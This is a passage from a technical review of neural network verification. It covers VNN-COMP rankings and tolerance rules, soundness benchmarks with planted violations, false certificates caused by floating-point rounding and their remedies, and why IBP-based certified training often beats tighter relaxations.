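| 2024, output format corrected | 8 | 1,200 | α,β-CROWN 1200.0 | NeuralSAT 1113.1 | PyRAT 1000.8 |
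| 2025, no tolerance | 7 | 1,600 | α,β-CROWN 1566.9 | NeuralSAT 1430.2 | PyRAT 1228.4 |
| 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 7 | 1,600 | α,β-CROWN 1600.0 | NeuralSAT 1360.1 | PyRAT 1218.5 |
| 2026 | 13 | 2,400 | α,β-CROWN 2344.0 | Vibecheck 2278.6 | PyRAT 1813.6 |

In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) at first gave NeuralSAT a score of 0 and ranked it last. NeuralSAT had found genuine counterexamples, but the scoring program counted them as wrong because their format differed slightly from the expected one. Correcting this moved NeuralSAT from eighth to second. After the correction, Marabou still had 402 penalties on safeNLP, where it solved 675 tasks but finished with −53,550 points.

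Scores from different years are not comparable, because they depend on the best tool in each year and on the benchmarks chosen. The number of properties that α,β-CROWN proves on a recurring benchmark is a better measure of progress. On TinyImageNet, a set of 200 image tasks, α,β-CROWN proved 131 in 2024, 137 in 2025 and 139 in 2026. On CIFAR-100, which also has 200 tasks, it proved 100 in 2025 and 127 in 2026. The tasks change from year to year, so small differences mean little. On safeNLP, for example, α,β-CROWN decided every task in all three years, but the number of true properties varied, from 421 to 433 to 418.

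### Complete in principle, but out of time

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, as in the two previous years. These tools are complete on ReLU networks in principle, but not under a time limit. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave no accepted answer on 209 of the 3,373 tasks (about 6%), and 190 of these were in five image classifier benchmarks.

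Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran a much larger test that shows how this affects certified accuracy. He trained six image classifiers with recent methods for obtaining networks that are robust and easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. The timeouts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another. The table's last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

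| Network | ε | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
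| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard network's, but the wide network might be more robust. Timeouts leave the question open, just as loose bounds do in an incomplete verifier. Developers who choose between these networks by certified accuracy may be choosing the one that is easier to verify.

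For the competition, Kaulen selected ten properties per network, three of which had timed out in his own test. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 tasks and Vibecheck 33. No other tool solved more than 20.

### How much of the ranking is due to tightness

The competition counts solved tasks and does not measure gaps. If one tool's lower bound on a margin is −0.01 and another's is −10, both return "unknown" and get 0 points.

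More than a third of α,β-CROWN's correct answers were counterexamples, which require a good search but not a tight bound. On a traffic-sign benchmark, every point earned was for a counterexample. n2v found more counterexamples than NeuralSAT but proved fewer than half as many properties.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN, which also splits, gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a simple baseline that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if all three fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On a malware benchmark, it proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting hardly helped there. On CIFAR-100 it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

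This comparison is not a controlled experiment. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and, on smaller networks, mixed-integer programming. The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark and made it harder by removing the properties that plain CROWN could prove.

The final score also depends heavily on how many kinds of network a tool supports. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and scored on 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11, Bright totaled about 1,000 points and PyRAT about 995. But PyRAT finished third and Bright seventh, because PyRAT also scored on most of the other benchmarks.

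The results also depend on tuning. Teams choose their own settings, and NNV's developers adapt their method to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings throughout. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions. A developer with a new kind of network may not know which settings to use, and could get worse results than they would expect from the ranking.

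### Contradictory answers and the tolerance rule

For most tasks, the organisers do not know the correct answer in advance. They accept a "holds" result unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false "holds" goes unpenalised if no tool finds one. Rounding makes it harder to decide which counterexamples are valid. In 2025, the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

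Kaulen and colleagues therefore published one ranking that required an exact violation on the organisers' machine and another that allowed an error of 10⁻⁶. In the exact ranking, NNV had 190 correct "holds" answers out of 200 tasks on CIFAR-100 and came first with a score of 100. With the tolerance, 19 of these answers were counted as incorrect, so its total fell to −1,140 points and its score to 0. For larger networks, NNV's developers had added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The report does not specify which benchmarks they used it on.

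Even the exact ranking contains this conflict. α,β-CROWN received points for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 tasks. Since 190 + 29 is 219, both tools must have received points for opposite answers on at least 19 tasks. The published results contain other such cases.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Accepted "holds" | Accepted "violated" | Minimum number of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench, 2024 | 32 | NeVer2: 23 | α,β-CROWN: 17 | 8 |
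| CIFAR-100, 2025, no tolerance | 200 | NNV: 190 | α,β-CROWN: 29 | 19 |
| safeNLP, 2025, no tolerance | 1,080 | SobolBox: 795 | α,β-CROWN: 647 | 362 |
| Adaptive cruise control, 2026 | 50 | α,β-CROWN: 34 | Vibecheck: 17 | 1 |

The 2026 rules allow such contradictions but limit their effect. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software on a CPU. There are then three possible outcomes:

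- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points, and any tool that answered "holds" loses 150.
- If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but tools that answered "holds" keep theirs.
- Otherwise the answer is incorrect and costs 150 points.

The network for max(x, y) on the unit square shows why the rule treats inputs and outputs differently. The property "output at most 1" is true on the square, but if the organisers allowed a tolerance on the inputs, a tool could submit x = 1.00005, get an output above 1 and appear to refute a correct proof. The 2026 rule rejects this input because it lies outside the square.

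The property "output below 1.00005" is also true, but the input x = 1, y = 0 gives an output of 1, which is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation. A tool that wrongly answers "violated" with this input gets 10 points, and a tool that proves the property still gets its 10. The rule therefore protects sound verifiers from false counterexamples, but it also rewards some of those counterexamples.

The rule can also protect an unsound verifier, because a false "holds" is not penalised if the violation is so small that it disappears on the organisers' machine. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since even their reference output is calculated with rounding.

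### Two results on vision transformers

The lack of known answers matters most on a benchmark of vision transformers. It contains two small networks of about 70,000 parameters, each with 100 images, at ε = 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and removed images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. Most of the remaining properties are therefore probably true, and no tool found a counterexample in 2024, 2025 or 2026. A program that always answered "holds" would have earned full points in all three years.

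An error here can go unpenalized, as happened with Marabou. Brix and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team found the competition version of Marabou to be unsound on these networks. Marabou computed bounds in the style of DeepPoly and then passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. Marabou's developers were still working on a fix when the 2024 report appeared.

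In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, answered "holds" on all 200 tasks. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT received no penalty, but this is weak evidence that it is sound, since Ladner and colleagues themselves warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

The result is surprising because ACT did much worse on other image classifiers. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. It also had ten incorrect results on two other benchmarks, although these may have been invalid counterexamples. The surprising result could still be correct, since the properties may all be true and a method can be unusually well suited to one architecture. ACT also has a built-in check that compares the computed bounds with real runs of the network, which can expose some unsound bounds.

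A single genuine counterexample would show that ACT made an error, but confirming its result would require independent proofs of the properties that no other tool could prove. Even if ACT's result on this benchmark were removed, which would raise α,β-CROWN's score there from 61.5 to 100, the order of the 2026 ranking would not change.

It would be better if tools provided evidence for "holds" that others could check, as they already do for "violated". Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until tools do this, finding unsound verifiers requires tests whose answers are known in advance.

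## Tests of whether verifiers are really sound

A "holds" answer applies to a working system only if three separate claims are true:

- the method is sound, so its bounds never exclude an output that the network can produce;
- the program carries out the method correctly;
- the proof covers the network as it runs on real hardware, which rounds the result of almost every calculation.

A soundness theorem covers only the method. A programming or rounding error can still make the verifier report that a property holds when it doesn't, and engineers are unlikely to discover the false result.

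### How a loose bound can hide an error

Suppose a developer writes the upper line of the triangle relaxation as ½z + ¼ instead of the correct ½z + ½, for a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1. At z = 1 the developer's line gives 0.75, but the ReLU returns 1, so the relaxation is unsound.

In the network for max(x, y), the faulty line gives an upper bound of ½(x + y) + ¼, which is at most 1.25. The true maximum is 1, so 1.25 is still a valid bound. It is also tighter than the correct triangle bound of 1.5, so the faulty verifier can prove more true properties and would look like an improvement. In other networks the same mistake makes the bound invalid. For a network that outputs only ReLU(x − y), the faulty upper bound is 0.75, but the true maximum is 1.

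A relaxation has to be valid for every possible input range. There are infinitely many ranges, so tests cannot establish this, but a mathematical proof can. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) automates the proof with ProveSound, which checks whether a proposed relaxation is sound. If it is not, a solver returns counterexamples, such as z = 1 here, which the method uses to calculate how far the relaxation is from being sound. The check covers only the formula, so a developer can still make a mistake when turning it into code.

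### Networks with planted violations

To find errors in a verifier, testers need properties they know to be false. The CIFAR-100 benchmark in the annual competition includes some for this purpose. According to Ladner and colleagues, about 18% of its tasks have a known violation. But most verifiers run an attack before they compute any bounds. If the attack finds the violation, the verifier answers "violated" without running the code that produces proofs, so that code goes untested.

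*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains 26 small networks built with 206 violations that attacks do not find. A verifier that returns "holds" on any of the corresponding 206 tasks has a bug.

1. For each network, they drew 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers each and assigned each input to one of two classes at random. Ten inputs received a planted violation. The other ten did not, so developers cannot assume that "violated" is always the right answer.
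2. They placed each violation near a corner of the ℓ∞ region, where every number differs from the original input by at least 98% of ε.
3. They trained the network to misclassify the planted points and to resist attacks everywhere else.
4. They attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They discarded every task on which an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the original 260.

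The two training goals conflict, because training the network to resist attacks tends to remove the planted violation too. Zhou and colleagues found that the network should misclassify the planted point by only a small margin, since a large margin makes the point easier to find. They also had to train on attacks from the last few hundred rounds, not just the newest ones. In two networks they examined, the planted points were on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 away from a correctly classified input, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2.

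The table gives the number of false "holds" answers, calculated from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report for each network.

| Verifier | Violations tested | False "holds" | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
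| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | none |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library they used to compute bounds. An average pooling layer moves a window across its input in fixed steps and outputs the average of the values in each window. auto_LiRPA handled every such layer as if the step equalled the window's width. When the two differed, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

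Comparing the two tools would have been a poor way to find this bug, because they shared the faulty code. The competition relies on such comparisons, which are informative only if the tools are independent. SuperSimple, the simple baseline in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA.

The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, as they did after Marabou produced false proofs on vision transformers in the 2023 competition.

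A verifier that never answers "holds" would pass this test, so passing is evidence of soundness only if the verifier can also prove some properties. On networks with average pooling, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved none of the 40 tasks without a planted violation, so their lack of errors there is weak evidence that they handle pooling correctly. On networks with one convolutional layer and no pooling, PyRAT proved 25% of such tasks and Marabou 45%, so their lack of errors there is better evidence. No verifier gave a false "holds" on any of the 137 planted violations in ReLU networks without pooling or attention layers.

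The 2026 competition included a newer version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 tasks. NeuralSAT received 8 penalties on it and α,β-CROWN received 1, while Vibecheck and PyRAT received none. The competition also penalizes invalid counterexamples, so these numbers are upper limits on the false proofs that the benchmark exposed.

### Bugs that planted violations miss

Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see whether the benchmark would reveal them. One bug shrank the input region and the range of every hidden neuron by a fixed percentage. On the four networks they tested, the tools gave no false "holds" results until the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool.

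Shrinking the region by just over 2% is enough to exclude the planted violation, but the verifiers still had to prove the property on the rest of the region, and their bounds were too loose to do so within 100 seconds. They therefore answered "unknown", and the bug had no visible effect. Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the benchmark detects bugs. It also shows that a verifier whose ranges are all 20% too narrow would have passed on these networks.

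A second inserted bug discarded a random share of the new subproblems during branch and bound. The verifier first returned a false "holds" when the bug discarded 38% to 45% of them. The share probably had to be this large because, with a smaller one, the verifier tends to run out of time before it can give a false proof. If each split creates two subproblems and the bug discards a share b, an average of 2(1 − b) remain. This is above 1 for any b below ½, so the list of subproblems tends to keep growing.

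ACT has a built-in check that compares the computed bounds with real runs on sampled inputs, so it needs no planted violations. In the earlier example, the faulty line implies that the ReLU's output never exceeds 0.75. When the network is run at x = 1 and y = 0, that ReLU outputs 1, which exposes the mistake even though the final bound of 1.25 is valid.

A random point in the unit square has a 1 in 32 chance of exposing this mistake, so 100 points will expose it about 96% of the time. The test takes little computation and works on any network. In a network with many inputs, however, random points rarely come close to a neuron's highest or lowest value, so they can miss a bound that is only slightly wrong. The test also cannot detect discarded subproblems if all the bounds the verifier computed are correct.

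A clean result also applies only to the version tested. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, a general-purpose software verifier, and ran its versions from 2018 to 2026 on programs with known answers. An error in one of its algorithms went unnoticed until they released the first edition of these tests. The number of incorrect verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved more tasks than before but gave 10 incorrect verdicts, and the 2026 version gave none but solved only half as many tasks.

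### Rounding and the order of operations

Even a correct program with a sound method usually proves something about an ideal network that calculates without rounding. Real computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits, which is one too few for 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds this sum to 2⁵³. The same three numbers can therefore give two different totals:

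(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The same thing happens with 2²⁴ (about 17 million) in the 32-bit format that most networks use. The 64-bit format has enough digits to get this smaller sum right in either order, so the result depends on the number format as well as the order.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor adds many of them in parallel. The order of the additions affects rounding, and it depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the processor handles at once. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or even in two runs on one machine.

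Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. The resulting range can still miss the result of a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order. For example, a verifier that calculates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 does no rounding and returns the range from 1 to 1, which is correct for exact arithmetic. A computer that calculates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ returns 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier had used this second order, it would have put 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 and returned a range from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

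Szász and colleagues proved more generally that correctly bounding the ideal network does not guarantee bounding the deployed one. Interval arithmetic does cover the deployed network if the hardware always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If the hardware's order can vary, the verifier may use an order that gives a range excluding a possible output. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not prevent this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

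They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly, on networks designed to behave differently in different environments. Every verifier failed this stricter requirement. Earlier work had shown that numerical error can produce false proofs. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited errors in a verifier's solver, and Jia and Rinard (2021) searched for inputs almost exactly ε from the point where the classification changes.

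### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

Networks designed to mislead a verifier do not show how often rounding matters otherwise. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined this question with a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L for the margin and certifies an input if

margin > L · ε.

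The program is formally verified, meaning that its developers proved mathematically that the code is correct, and it calculates with exact fractions. Murray still found false certificates for all three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had used. The certificates were false because the networks, unlike the program, round their calculations.

For the networks as originally trained, these false certificates were at tiny radii, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched around every certified test image and found no violation. The search could have missed violations, but rounding errors this small are unlikely to matter when most images have more margin than they need.

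The result changes if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray altered the three networks to increase their rounding errors without changing what they compute in exact arithmetic, apart from a small effect on which neurons are active. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. At the standard radii, at least 24 certificates (0.25% of those issued) were false for MNIST, 204 (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10.

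Manino and colleagues found a small effect in unaltered networks. When they translated two competition benchmarks into C code, none of the known counterexamples still worked for 2 of the 208 violated properties. A developer who trained a network in-house and has proofs with comfortable margins can probably tolerate 32-bit rounding, but a customer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier cannot assume that the rounding is tolerable.

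### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy secures all three claims.

| Remedy | What it secures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding | the program's own arithmetic | wider bounds |
| Error margin in the certificate | the deployed network, under standard rounding rules | fewer certificates |
| Verifying the actual code | the deployed network, for one implementation | time; most tasks remain unsolved |
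| Fixed-point arithmetic | the deployed network, if the verifier allows for its rounding | converting the network |
| Formally verified certifier | the method and the program | a simpler, often looser method |
| Independently checked proofs | each answer, even if the program has bugs | time and storage for proofs |

Outward rounding has very small drawbacks in 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT uses sound rounding on ordinary processors, but its developers do not claim that its rounding is sound on graphics processors. The drawbacks can be much larger when a verifier also allows for rounding in the network's own arithmetic. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, adds an allowance for each multiplication, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. In Murray's tests, its 32-bit version verified almost nothing on four of five networks. Even in a configuration that undercounts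 the rounding, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0%.

Murray classifies DeepPoly as sound for networks with rounding, yet it failed two of the tests by Szász and colleagues. Murray and Szász's group disagree about which deployments a proof should cover. DeepPoly accounts for rounding, but its guarantee does not cover every precision and order of operations that the deployed network might use.

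### Adding an error margin

Murray's own method subtracts the possible rounding error from the margin before certifying an input. The new condition is

margin − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the original input and E₂ bounds it at any other input in the region. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz constant only applies to the ideal network. The argument has to go from the real network's margin to the ideal network's margin, move to another input, and then return to the real network.

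For example, let the margin be 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3. Without rounding, the margin minus Lε is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the input is robust. If E₁ = 0.1 and E₂ = 0.15, subtracting them leaves 0.25, and the input is still certified. If both are 0.3, the result is −0.1 and the verifier returns "unknown".

The bounds on rounding hold for any order of additions within a neuron. Murray can tighten them by running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic for each input, which replaces some worst-case estimates with measurements. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each version certifies, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and the two EMNIST rows are for handwritten characters.

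| Network | Ideal network | With error margin | With margin and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because rounding takes up a much larger part of its margin. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the term L · ε grows with the radius. The input is about 207 times as large as ε on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times on EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point.

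Certification takes at most 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, including the measurement. The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, but it certified nothing on the networks with altered weights. It also certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which limits its use because many large models run at 16 bits or fewer.

Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the theory behind the method. The certifier is a separate Python program with no machine-checked proof. Murray developed both the proofs and the program with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT.

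Worst-case error margins may be too large for language models. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) measured rounding differences across four types of graphics processor to check whether a cloud provider had run the right model. For transformers, including one with 8 billion parameters, the worst-case bounds for single operations were 100 to 1,000 times as large as the measured errors. Margins based on measured errors would be much smaller, but they would not rule out larger errors.

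### Verifying the code or changing the arithmetic

Another way to account for rounding is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues did this for C code, where the order of operations and the number format are explicit. The proof applies to that code if the compiler and the math library behave as the verifier assumes.

The main obstacle is scale. With 15 minutes of processor time per task, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks on one group of small networks, 16 of 96 on a second and 6 of 96 on a third. Only one of the eight software verifiers solved any of the 331 tasks from the neural network competition, and it solved 80.

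These tools can also have bugs, although most of their errors were of the less dangerous kind. Of their 225 incorrect verdicts, 215 were false alarms, in which a tool reported a violation that did not exist. The other 10 were false "safe" verdicts, all from the tool PeSCo, and made up almost a third of the 34 "safe" verdicts it gave.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed small unit. Adding these multiples involves no rounding, so the order of addition does not affect the result as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can store. Multiplication still involves rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get proofs that cover the deployed network. The developer has to convert the network first, which changes its outputs slightly and may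 reduce its accuracy.

### Proving the verifier correct or checking its answers

Formally verifying a certifier removes programming errors, but it is easiest for simple methods. Tobler and colleagues could verify theirs because its final check is a short calculation. This simplicity makes the bound looser, because a single Lipschitz constant has to hold for all inputs. On CIFAR-10, the certifier proved 46.1% of test images robust and attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not, which left 20.5% undecided.

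Computing with exact fractions is also slow. Preparing the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours, although developers have to do this only once per network. Murray cut the time to about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding error, with almost identical results.

A large verifier such as α,β-CROWN would be much harder to prove correct. Its developers could instead make it output a proof with each "holds" answer, for a small independent program to check. The checker must also be correct, but it is far shorter than the verifier. Isac and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022, and Duong and colleagues presented further work on it at NeurIPS 2025. Zhou and colleagues point out that the 2022 method works with only one verifier.

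For example, to prove "output below 1.25" for the max network, the verifier can write down the two cases from the earlier split, x ≥ y and x ≤ y, with the constraints that limit the output f to at most 1 in each. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the constraints in each case contradict f ≥ 1.25. For larger networks, the verifier also supplies a multiplier for each constraint, so the checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions, and does not need to search for a proof. If the verifier omitted a case or used a wrong bound, the check fails. A successful check does not cover rounding in the deployed network, because the constraints describe an ideal network without rounding.

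The amount of storage and checking a proof needs depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are, because the proof needs a separate calculation for every final case. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, improving the first bound from −1 to −0.8 reduces the estimated number of final cases from 1,024 to 256.

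## Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Besides tightening the verifier's bounds, developers can train a network for which even loose bounds are good enough. This approach, called certified training, produced the MNIST networks with the smallest gaps in the 2019 barrier experiment. In practice, training with the loosest relaxation, interval bound propagation (IBP), often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter ones.

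### How certified training works

Training adjusts a network's weights in small gradient steps to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network classifies the training images badly. For a classifier with two classes and margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). To make the network robust, training should use the smallest margin in the region around each image, but computing it exactly at every step would take too long. Adversarial training instead uses the smallest margin an attack finds, and certified training uses a lower bound on the margin, computed with a relaxation. The table gives invented margins for one image.

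| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the original image | 3 | 0.05 |
| Smallest found by an attack | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| True worst case | 1 | 0.31 |
| Lower bound from IBP | −1 | 1.31 |

The certified loss is high here because the bounds are loose, even though the network is robust. Certified training therefore favours weights that make the bounds tight, as in the 2019 experiment.

### The comparison of five relaxations

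Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. hBox treats the weighted sums exactly but uses intervals for unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden neurons' ranges from IBP and uses CROWN only for the output. The tightness column gives the average certified radius (described earlier) for an MNIST network with ordinary training, so a higher value means a tighter relaxation. The other columns give certified accuracy in percent, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

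| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP came first on every dataset. It lost only on a fully connected FashionMNIST network, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

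The hBox result shows that the difficulty is in finding good weights. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it would certify at least 86.8% of the MNIST images on the network trained with IBP. Gradient descent on the hBox loss did not find weights that good, even though they exist. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation would always do at least as well.

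### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. First, it can jump when a parameter changes slightly. An example is the neuron ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a parameter adjusted in training. The neuron's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1, and for w near 0 its true minimum output is 0. Under the smaller-area rule described earlier, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 when w is slightly below 0, which gives a lower bound of 0. When w is slightly above 0, CROWN uses the line with slope 1, and the bound drops to about −1. The gradient just below 0 is zero, so it doesn't reflect the nearby drop. IBP gives the correct bound of 0 on both sides.

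hBox has a similar problem, because it switches from intervals to an exact treatment when a neuron becomes stable. DeepZ has no jumps, but its bounds are highly sensitive to the weights, which is the second property. Its lines have slope u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on the weights of earlier layers. Moving the first layer's weights along a straight line changes an IBP bound piecewise linearly. A DeepZ or CROWN bound changes as a ratio of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with only two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer. That figure is a worst case, but such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

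Five relaxations are weak evidence of a cause, especially as CROWN has both problems. To isolate the effect of jumps, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every range before each ReLU by 1 at both ends, and certified accuracy on MNIST fell to 80.0%. They then widened the ranges by amounts that varied between 0 and 1, which is strictly tighter but makes the bounds jump as the weights change. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps, so the extra tightness helped, but it averaged 57.0% with very many.

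"On the Paradox of Certified Training" also tests modifications meant to repair the tighter relaxations. Removing one problem usually made another worse, and none of the modified versions did better than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sensitivity cause the problem, removing them should let tighter relaxations train better networks than looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many copies of the network, each with a little Gaussian noise added to its weights. (Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input instead.) In the example above, at w = 0 about half the copies give a bound of 0 and the others a bound near −1, so the average is about −½, and it changes gradually as w changes.

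Their first method, PGPE, evaluates the loss on pairs of noisy copies of the network and uses the differences to estimate which way to move the weights. The table gives certified accuracy for a small convolutional network, CNN3. The same complete verifier checked every network, so differences in certification method cannot explain the results.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
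|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beats IBP in all four rows, which supports the explanation. But the reversal is partly due to IBP losing 3 to 4 points in every row, probably because PGPE only estimates the gradient roughly. At the two larger radii, DeepPoly leads by less than half a point, and IBP with ordinary gradients still has the best result.

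PGPE takes too much computation for larger networks, so Balauca and colleagues also tried averaging the ordinary gradients of two noisy copies. On CNN5, a CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters, this raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy at radius 2/255 from 53.16% to 54.91%. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly was well ahead of IBP training, which reached 45.36% on the same network. Whether tighter relaxations train worse networks therefore depends on the network and the radius, and tighter bounds seem to help most in deeper networks at small radii.

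### Why IBP training costs accuracy

Training with IBP is easier for gradient descent, but it restricts what the network can compute. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this by dividing the width of the smallest box around the true outputs by the width of the IBP box. The ratio is 1 when IBP is exact.

For example, suppose a network without ReLUs computes h₁ = x + y and h₂ = x − y, then outputs h₁ + h₂ = 2x. If x and y can each change by ε, the output changes by at most 2ε. IBP bounds the change in h₁ and h₂ by 2ε each and the change in the output by 4ε, so the ratio of the true bound to the IBP bound is ½. IBP loses precision here because y reaches the output once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. IBP is exact only if all paths from an input to an output have the same sign.

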